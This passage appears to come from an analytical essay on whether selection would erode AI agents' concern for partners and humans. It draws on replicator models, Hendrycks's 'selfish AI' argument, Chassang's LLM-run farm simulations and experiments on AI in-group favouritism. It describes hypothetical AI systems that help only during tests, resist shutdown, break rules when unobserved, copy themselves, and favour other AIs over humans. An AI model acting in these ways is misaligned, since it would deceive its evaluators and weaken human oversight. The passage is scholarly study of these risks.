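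Mixing in some of the old training would also protect a homeostatic agent less than it protected the language models. Suppose 5 per cent of the agent's episodes, about the proportion of safety samples in the chemistry experiment, still use the coupled reward with w = 0.5, and the rest use a reward that counts only its own energy. If the agent can't tell the two kinds of episode apart, it learns as if w were 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. In the squared-drive example, it passes food only if w is above 0.27, so about 55 per cent of episodes would have to use the coupled reward. A few safety samples were enough for the language models because the chemistry material did not reward the opposite behaviour.

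### How quickly could a selfish variant take over?

The average weight falls when selfish variants spread faster than coupled ones, even if no agent's weight ever changes. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes this process with the standard replicator equation, in which a variant's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness, divided by the average fitness.

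Suppose a selfish variant's fitness is higher than that of coupled agents by 5 per cent of the average in every round. It is easiest to follow the ratio of coupled to selfish agents, because this falls by the same proportion throughout:

ratio after t rounds = starting ratio × e^(−0.05t)

When coupled agents make up 99 per cent of the population, the ratio is 99. When they make up 1 per cent, it is 1/99. The time between these points therefore satisfies

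99 × e^(−0.05t) = 1/99

e^(0.05t) = 99² = 9,801

t = ln(9,801) / 0.05 = 9.19 / 0.05 ≈ 184 rounds

If the advantage compounds once per round, the change takes about 188 rounds. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the same change takes about 919 rounds.

The decline is hard to notice at first. The selfish variant takes 48 rounds to grow from 1 to 10 per cent of the population, then only 88 more to reach 90 per cent. 184 rounds take about 15 years if developers replace their agents monthly, but about six months if a program copies the best agents every day.

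The calculation assumes a constant advantage, which is roughly true if agents meet at random, help takes 1 unit from the helper, and an agent's fitness is about 20 units. Relatedness (r) slows or reverses the decline of coupled agents. If the recipient gains 3 units and r is 0.2, coupled agents recover 0.6 of the unit they lose, so the selfish variant's advantage falls to 2 per cent and the change takes about 460 rounds. If r is above one third, coupled agents spread instead.

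A developer who can recognise selfish agents can cancel their advantage by removing only some of them. If a 5 per cent advantage compounds once per round, removing one selfish agent in 21 each round is enough, because 1.05 × 20/21 = 1.

### What copying does to relatedness

Copying a model can produce much higher relatedness than is found within families. Suppose a company runs many copies of a coupled version and many of a selfish one, and each copy works only with copies of its own version. Coupled agents then always have coupled partners and selfish agents never do, so r is 1. Selection therefore favours any help that adds more to the recipient's fitness than it takes from the helper's.

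This protection lasts only if the company makes any change to a whole team at once, which keeps r at 1. If a customer fine-tunes one copy to be selfish and leaves it in a team with nine unmodified copies, it receives their help and gives none. If the company then copies the best-performing individuals and assigns them to teams at random, r falls to about zero and the selfish version spreads.

Relatedness among copies doesn't preserve help for outsiders. Suppose two versions of a model help their own copies equally, but one also helps outsiders, which lowers its fitness by 5 per cent. Outsiders don't carry the coupling, so helping them doesn't increase the number of coupled agents. The version that helps them would fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in the same 184 rounds. It could keep its share only if outsiders gave something back, for instance by paying for its services or choosing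 to keep it in use.

### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems in general. Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI development is likely to meet all three, since companies build different systems for different purposes, base new ones on old ones, and imitate those that succeed.

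Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as how widely it spreads. A system is selfish if it tends to spread itself at the expense of others, whatever its motives. Selfish systems have an advantage because they have more options. One that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught may behave lawfully most of the time, but it does better when breaking the law is to its advantage. A system that is hard to switch off also tends to outlast one that isn't. If some developers build altruistic systems, others can build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Coupled agents would have a similar disadvantage if they spent time and energy on partners that their rivals spent on their owners' tasks.

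Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms that support altruism in nature would protect humans. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer. Groups that include humans would lose to groups made up entirely of AI systems once humans contributed nothing. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other, much as copies do in the example above. Hendrycks reverses the inequality in Hamilton's rule, which requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be smaller than relatedness. The correct rule supports the same conclusion, because humans don't carry the AI systems' traits.

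### Who does the selecting?

Boudry and Friederich give the main reply in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people keep aggressive dogs from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to improve, release or withdraw.

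Boudry and Friederich expect this to hold even in a competitive market if customers and regulators reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has a wider range of uses and its inner workings are harder to understand. They also note that breeders have produced fighting dogs, and that an army might select AI systems for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that selfish systems would probably emerge if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

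The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between breeding and open ecosystems in an April 2026 paper, which The Living Library summarises in *Evolvable AI*. They are less confident that breeders will stay in control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

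Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, their response to Boudry's commentary on their paper, that even breeding can go wrong, because testers see only how a system behaves and may miss rare failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also selected on outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has nothing to gain by deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

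That last point is fair for a single conversation but weaker for a whole line of products. Hendrycks notes that people may adopt systems that only appear useful, and if developers build on the versions users like best, misleading behaviour can affect which ones survive. The same could happen with coupled agents. A variant that helped only during tests would pass them and keep more of its food than one that always helped.

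Buyers' preferences can preserve helping only towards those the buyers care about. A warehouse owner has a reason to buy robots that share battery power with the owner's other robots. If they also recharge a competitor's robots, the owner pays for the electricity and gets nothing back. Even when buyers value the help, if a selfish version is 5 per cent more productive and therefore spreads 5 per cent faster, buyers' preference for the helpful version must increase its sales by more than 5 per cent.

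### Can agents enforce helping?

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks's argument needed a formal model like those common in biology and economics. Chassang provides one for the case where humans set the agents' first principles and then lose control. He uses it to examine whether agents can keep each other helpful by refusing to deal with unhelpful ones.

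The agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, so they need to trade to brew beer. Each farm divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. When a farm dies, surviving farms that have invested more in expansion are more likely to take over its place, so helping humans directly reduces fitness. Altruists that give away half their beer expand half as fast as selfish farms with the same trades, and would fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in about 13 generations.

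Enforcers also share their beer with humans, but refuse to trade with farms that don't. This keeps selfish farms out at first. However, a farm that shares its beer and trades with everyone does just as well as the enforcers around it, because nobody checks whether it enforces the rule. Such farms can become more common by chance, and selfish farms can then spread by trading with them. Requiring trading partners to be enforcers leaves the same problem, because nobody checks whether farms enforce that requirement either.

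Norm enforcers solve this by trading only with farms that follow all their rules, including this one. Selfish farms can then trade only with each other, which leaves them few partners when they are rare. If norm enforcers give away half their beer, they can resist selfish farms that make up less than a third of the population. Above a third, selfish farms find enough partners among themselves to expand faster than the norm enforcers.

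Norm enforcers need more than two thirds of the population to win, while selfish farms need only one third, so random changes are more likely to produce a selfish population. In Chassang's simplified model with ten farms, rare mutations and half the beer going to humans, norm enforcers make up the whole population only about 0.2 per cent of the time in the long run.

Pragmatic norm enforcers share beer and refuse trades only when they form a large majority. Otherwise they behave like selfish farms, so they lose nothing by being outnumbered. When mutations are rare and the thresholds are suitable, they make up the whole population at least half the time.

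Chassang also ran simulations in which an OpenAI language model made the decisions for 100 farms, guided by short written constitutions. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms died and were replaced by copies of others. Each farm also had a one-in-four chance of having one randomly chosen rule rewritten, and it revised its constitution based on its results. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting constitution.

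| Starting constitution | Total beer sent to humans | Share of beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent a larger share of their beer to humans than ordinary enforcers did, but hardly more beer in total, because they refused so many trades. Pragmatic norm enforcers sent the largest share and the most beer in total. Enforcement slowed the decline in sharing but didn't stop it. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions sent only about 6 per cent of their beer to humans, and sharing also declined among pragmatic norm enforcers. Besides selection, rewriting probably contributed to the decline, since there are many more ways to weaken a rule about sharing than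 to restore it.

Coupled agents that help each other have an easier problem than Chassang's farms in one respect, because food given to another agent can keep a coupled partner alive, whereas beer sent to humans never helps any farm expand. Their problem is harder in another respect, because many homeostatic agents can feed themselves, while Chassang's farms can't brew beer alone. Refusing to deal with a selfish variant would stop it from spreading only if the variant lost more from being refused than it gained by not helping. Enforcement also requires agents to know how their partners treat others, which Chassang's farms could learn by reading each other's constitutions before every trade.

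## Why does coupling narrow to those who are coupled in return?

Refusing to deal with selfish agents is a drastic way to keep help from them. A coupled agent could instead deal with everyone but give strong weight to the drives of some partners, typically similar or reciprocating ones, and little or none to those of others. Selection tends to favour this parochial coupling because it directs help to other coupled agents, which pass the coupling on, whereas helping everyone also benefits selfish variants.

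### Helping everyone or only the coupled

Suppose half of a large population is coupled and agents meet in random pairs. As in the earlier examples, help takes 1 unit of fitness from the helper and gives the recipient 3. If coupled agents help everyone, they again fall behind selfish agents by 1. If they can recognise each other and help nobody else, they receive just as much help but give up only 0.5 on average, and selfish agents receive nothing.

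| Coupled agents help | They give up | They receive | Their net gain | Selfish agents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Only each other | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Agents meet at random in both cases, so r across all encounters is zero. But when coupled agents help only each other, every recipient is also a carrier, so r between giver and recipient is 1. Each gift then adds 1 × 3 − 1 = 2 to the coupled agents' advantage, and they give in half of their encounters, which gives them their lead of 1.0. Since selection favours w = r, as shown earlier, an agent should put a weight of 1 on partners it knows to be coupled and zero on partners it knows to be selfish, unless it has a stake in them.

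Targeted helpers also do better than indiscriminate ones. Suppose a quarter of the population helps everyone, a quarter helps only coupled agents of either kind, and half is selfish. Targeted helpers gain 1.0 on average, selfish agents 0.75 and indiscriminate helpers 0.5. A targeted helper's lead over an indiscriminate one always equals the share of selfish agents, because it saves 1 unit each time it meets a selfish agent. It does better than a selfish agent only if targeted helpers make up more than a third of all coupled agents. Below that share, selfish agents receive enough from indiscriminate helpers to do better than targeted ones.

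Once no selfish agents remain, targeted and indiscriminate helpers do equally well, so their proportions can change by chance. If targeted helpers fall below a third of the population, a selfish variant can invade again by exploiting the indiscriminate ones. Chassang's enforcers were vulnerable in much the same way.

### Familiar companions

An agent that targets its help needs a way to tell who is coupled. Animals can't inspect each other's genes, but those they grow up with are usually relatives. The simulated parents described earlier fed their own young mostly because the young were born beside them.

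Rats also appear to rely on familiarity. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a container that only the free rat could open. They repeated this for an hour a day over 12 days and counted how many free rats learned to open the container. The free rats were all white Sprague-Dawleys, and the other strain in the study was the black-and-white Long-Evans.

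| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain only | Cagemate of own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Own strain only | Stranger of own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Own strain only | Stranger of other strain | 4 of 16 |
| Shared a cage with one rat of other strain | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Shared a cage with one rat of other strain | Stranger of other strain | 8 of 12 |
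| Raised by other strain from birth | Stranger of own strain | 1 of 8 |
| Raised by other strain from birth | Stranger of other strain | 5 of 8 |

Living with a single Long-Evans rat for two weeks was enough to make most rats free trapped strangers of that strain. Rats fostered from birth by another strain mostly didn't free strangers of their own. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the rest, but anxiety can't easily explain why they freed one strain and not the other. The results suggest that rats learn which kinds of rat to help from the rats they live with. In the wild this would usually favour relatives, but in the fostering experiment it led rats to help their foster strain instead of their own.

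Other experiments are less consistent. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* reports that four of seven studies found differences between strains or levels of familiarity. In one, adult rats favoured their own group but adolescents did not.

### Tags and favours

A visible tag, such as a colour, lets agents choose whom to help even if they have never met. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod (2006) simulated agents on a grid, each with one of four tags. Each agent inherited one rule for whether to help neighbours with its own tag and another for neighbours with a different tag. Towards the end of 2,000 cycles, 75 per cent of agents helped only those with their own tag, 15 per cent helped everyone, 8 per cent helped nobody and 2 per cent helped only those with other tags. Doubling or halving the main settings made little difference.

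A selfish agent in this model can have any tag, so tags alone don't show who is a helper. Tags support cooperation largely because offspring live near their parents, so a neighbour with the same tag is often a relative. Later work on the model attributed the cooperation mainly to this clustering, with tags playing a smaller role in maintaining it.

Without clustering, a tag works only to the extent that it is hard to fake. Suppose all coupled agents in the half-coupled population display a tag and help anyone who has it. They do better than the selfish agents as long as fewer than half of the selfish agents fake the tag. That limit falls to about 17 per cent if coupled agents make up only 10 per cent of the population, and to about 2 per cent if they make up 1 per cent. Faking also tends to spread, because it brings a selfish agent 1.5 units per encounter in the half-coupled population. The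 tag lasts only if faking lowers fitness by more than this gain, and the same condition applies to impostors in the secret handshake.

Past behaviour is harder to fake. Suppose half the population are reciprocators, which help a new partner once and continue only if it helps them too. Two reciprocators gain 2 units each at every meeting. A reciprocator with a selfish partner loses 1 unit at the first meeting, and the partner gains 3. After one meeting, reciprocators have averaged 0.5 and selfish agents 1.5, just as if the reciprocators helped everyone. After two meetings both groups have averaged 1.5, and after ten the reciprocators have averaged 9.5 while the selfish agents are still at 1.5.

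Among homeostatic agents, however, a partner may refuse to help simply because it is hungry. A reciprocator that mistakes this for selfishness will stop helping. A shortage could therefore stop agents from helping each other even though their coupling weights have not changed.

### Choosing a partner

In the models so far, agents meet by chance or through family. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let any two agents leave their current partners if both would rather pair with each other. Pairs can also agree on who does what and take turns. Wang and Wu assume that agents keep re-pairing until nobody can improve their match and then compare the fitness of different types.

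In one of their examples, a pair can earn at most 10 units, but only if one partner takes a role worth 8 and the other a role worth 2. If both insist on the better role, each gets 3. The types fare as follows:

- Selfish agents both insist on the better role and get 3 each.
- Agents that value their partner's fitness as much as their own (w = 1) can take turns and average 5. But they care only about the total, so they will also stay with a partner that always takes the 8.
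- Parochial agents value the pair's total, but only when the partner is of their own type. They seek each other out, take turns and average 5.

Suppose half the population has w = 1 and the other half are exploiters, who want a total of 10 but prefer to get the larger share. If a fifth of each half is in mixed pairs, the agents with w = 1 average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, while the exploiters average 5.6. Parochial agents avoid this because they don't value payoffs to partners of another type, so when one of them takes the role worth 2, the 8 goes to an agent with the same preferences.

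Lower coupling weights can instead prevent help that would benefit both agents. If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 1.5, agents with a weight of 0.5 won't help, although each would gain 0.5 if both did. Wang and Wu show that for every fixed weight between 0 and 1, there is some game in which another type does better. Their parochial type does at least as well as any competitor in every game they consider, whether it is rare or common.

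This remains true when agents can't see each other's types. A parochial agent in a bad match can propose a new pairing meant for its own kind. If an agent of another type accepts, the parochial agent loses nothing it cares about, so it has no reason not to propose. An agent that cares about its own share might end up worse off with the wrong partner, so it may stay in its current match and go on being exploited.

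Wang and Wu contrast their result with the view, dating back to Hamilton, that assortment sustains altruism. When agents choose their partners, a competing type can create assortment by pairing only with its own kind. Altruists then fall behind if they cooperate less effectively among themselves than the competing type does.

But partner choice doesn't always work against ordinary coupling. In the 3-for-1 case, a selfish agent and a helper gain 2 units between them, while two helpers gain 4, so an agent with w = 1 would leave a selfish partner for another helper. Wang and Wu proved that such agents are safe whenever the best outcome for a pair gives both partners the same. They are at risk in tasks with unequal roles, such as when one agent forages in a dangerous place while the other guards the store. A squared drive offers some protection even there. Two moderately hungry agents have a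 lower combined drive than one starving agent and one full one, so a coupled agent would prefer a partner that shares the burden.

The model also leaves out the time and effort of finding a partner. If the search is long or difficult, or few partners are available, parochial agents would do worse than the theorem suggests. Wang and Wu do cite experiments in which people chose their partners, and these often found that like-minded people paired up and cooperated more.

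### Rival groups

Conflict between groups gives agents another reason to limit their concern. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated groups of early humans that sometimes fought. By parochialism they meant hostility towards other groups, which goes further than withholding help. In their model, neither parochialism nor altruism towards one's own group could survive alone, because each lowered an individual's payoff. The two could spread together, because parochialism led to fights and groups with many altruists were more likely to win them.

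If human concern narrowed this way, it should be weakest towards rivals. In the brain-imaging study *Empathic Responses Are Reduced to Competitive but Not Non-Competitive Outgroups*, people rated the physical pain of someone from their own group or from one of two other groups. They felt less empathy only for the group they saw as competing with theirs.

Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, connected such responses to whether people help. Football fans watched a supporter of their own team or of a rival team in pain, and could then reduce that person's pain by taking some of it themselves. Activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, best predicted helping a fellow supporter, together with how much concern the participants reported. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the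 brain's reward system, and a low opinion of the rival best predicted failure to help a rival.

The response to a rival therefore resembles a negative coupling weight more than a weight of zero. The brain regions involved are less certain. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* pooled results from many scanning experiments and linked stronger empathy for the in-group to the medial prefrontal cortex, not the insula.

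People favour their own group even when the groups are plainly arbitrary and nobody gains by it, so conflict can't be the whole explanation. Montrey and Shultz (2019) raise this objection to accounts based on conflict or informative tags in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*. They propose that favouritism can arise because people tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group.

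### Reading a partner through one's own body

Perception can also narrow coupling between homeostatic agents, without any selection. A partner's drive can affect an agent only if the agent has some way of knowing it. In most of Yoshida and Man's experiments, the program gave the agent its partner's energy level, but in the last one the agent had to infer it.

Each agent displayed an expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed neural network calculated from its energy. Both agents had the same network, much as animals of one species have similar faces. The possessor, the agent with access to food, trained a second network, the decoder, to estimate its own energy from its own expression. It could check these estimates because it sensed its own energy directly. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression and used the result to estimate the partner's drive, which it gave a weight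 of 0.5.

Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times. In the grid, pairs survived together for an average of 356 steps when the possessor only saw its partner's expression and 2,147 steps when the possessor was coupled. They survived for up to 2,812 steps when a coupled possessor also used the decoded energy to choose its actions.

Unexpectedly, coupled pairs survived for 1,628 steps even with an untrained decoder. An untrained network still turns different expressions into different numbers, so in some runs the possessor may have received, by chance, a signal that fell when it fed its partner. Training the decoder made no clear difference to possessors with coupling alone, because the results varied so much between runs. It made a clear difference to possessors that also observed their partner, which survived only 1,100 to 1,200 steps with an untrained decoder. In the simpler food-sharing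 task, an untrained decoder did not help.

The method assumes that both agents express hunger in the same way. Suppose, to simplify, that an expression is a single number. The helper's kind displays ten times its deficit, and another kind displays five times its deficit. A partner of the other kind with a deficit of 0.6 displays 3, which the helper reads as a deficit of 0.3. If drive is the square of the deficit, the helper estimates that a meal of 0.1 would reduce the partner's drive by 0.05, but the true reduction would be 0.11. If the helper's own deficit is 0.2, it needs a weight above 0.6 to give the food away, compared with 0.27 for an equally hungry partner of its own kind. A helper with a weight of 0.5 would feed its own kind and let the other go hungry, even though it gives both the same weight.

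A helper can also overestimate its partner's hunger. A partner that displays twenty times its deficit looks twice as hungry as it is. If both agents have a true deficit of 0.2, the helper will give up its meal at a weight of only 0.43, when the correct threshold is 1. A selfish variant could exploit this by exaggerating its hunger, just as one could fake a tag.

Humans would be even harder for such an agent to read. They have no energy level on the agent's scale, and they show distress through faces, voices and words that don't resemble the agent's own expressions. Even an agent with a high coupling weight on humans could neglect them, because its estimate of their drive would be wrong.

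A designer could address this by training a separate decoder on people whose condition is known and putting human need and the agent's own drive on a common scale. Experience might also help, as it seemed to for the rats that had lived with another strain. But an agent can check guesses about its own energy at every step, while it needs someone else to tell it whether it has judged a person's condition correctly.

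### Do AI systems favour each other?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models treat other AI systems as their own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 models questions with one correct answer, after showing them that seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer under each description of the other participants.

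| Description of the other participants | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Members of the model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed AI systems more often than they followed unlabelled participants. They followed humans slightly less often than unlabelled participants, but this difference was not statistically significant. A meaningless division into blue and green groups produced a larger gap than the one between AI and humans. When the models reasoned before answering, they adopted the unlabelled participants' wrong answer only 6.7 per cent of the time, and most of the group effects disappeared.

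Dividing resources is closer to helping. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents based on language models into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when both groups were AI, but this favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as entirely human.

Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that the models learned favouritism from human writing and also learned a norm of treating humans well, which they apply only when they believe they are dealing with a human. Soffer and colleagues likewise suspect that training models to defer to people may keep them from treating humans as outsiders. If so, the models' concern for humans depends on developers continuing to train for it.

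Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that language models tended to prefer text written by language models. This could be a preference for a familiar style rather than for other language models.

None of these experiments measures a coupling weight, because the models had no energy to lose and an agent that divided points between two others gave up nothing. The results show that group labels can affect whom a model trusts or favours, but they don't show how much it would sacrifice for another AI system or a person.

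### Concern for strangers

One objection is that people often help unrelated strangers who will never return the favour. Akdeniz and colleagues use this against the idea that assortment and hidden preferences explain morality. They point out that genetic assortment is not unusually high in humans, that human morality extends to people with a relatedness of zero, and that humans are better than other animals at judging each other's preferences. Culture can create assortment that genes don't, for instance when people with similar values associate, but this doesn't explain concern for people outside their group.

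Wide concern may persist partly because telling agents apart takes effort. In the earlier comparison of targeted and indiscriminate helpers, suppose that recognising coupled partners reduces fitness by 0.05 units per encounter. Targeting then does better than helping everyone only while selfish agents make up more than 5 per cent of the population. Below that level, indiscriminate helpers become more common, but if targeted helpers fall below a third of the population, selfish agents spread again. Under the replicator equation these swings grow, and they can end with only selfish agents left. Saving effort can therefore widen concern for a time, but for wide concern to last, something else has to keep selfish agents rare.

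How often partners meet again may also matter. Wang and Wu cite a 2026 model by Avataneo in which selection favours treating everyone alike when repeated interaction is unlikely, and preferring particular partners when it is likely. Treating everyone alike would then suit a large society better than a small village. If the model is right, agents that constantly change partners would have less reason to become parochial than agents in fixed teams.

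People also learn whom to care about. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that participants' empathy for another person's pain rose or fell after they watched people with high or low empathy. A society can spread concern for outsiders this way, or indifference just as easily, without any change in relatedness. Selection would still work against the learned concern if those who act on it leave fewer copies of themselves or attract fewer imitators.

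Parochial coupling can also favour dissimilar agents. Wang and Wu describe a population split equally between two types, in which agents value a partner's success only if the partner is of the other type. In a prisoner's dilemma, mixed pairs cooperate and earn 4 each, while agents paired with their own type would earn only 3. Agents therefore seek partners of the other type, and no rare variant can do better. If one type becomes too common, its surplus members have to pair with each other and earn less, which restores the balance.

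Coupling between artificial agents and people could last for a similar reason if each did better with the other than with its own kind. This coupling would become less secure as artificial agents became able to do everything they needed with one another.
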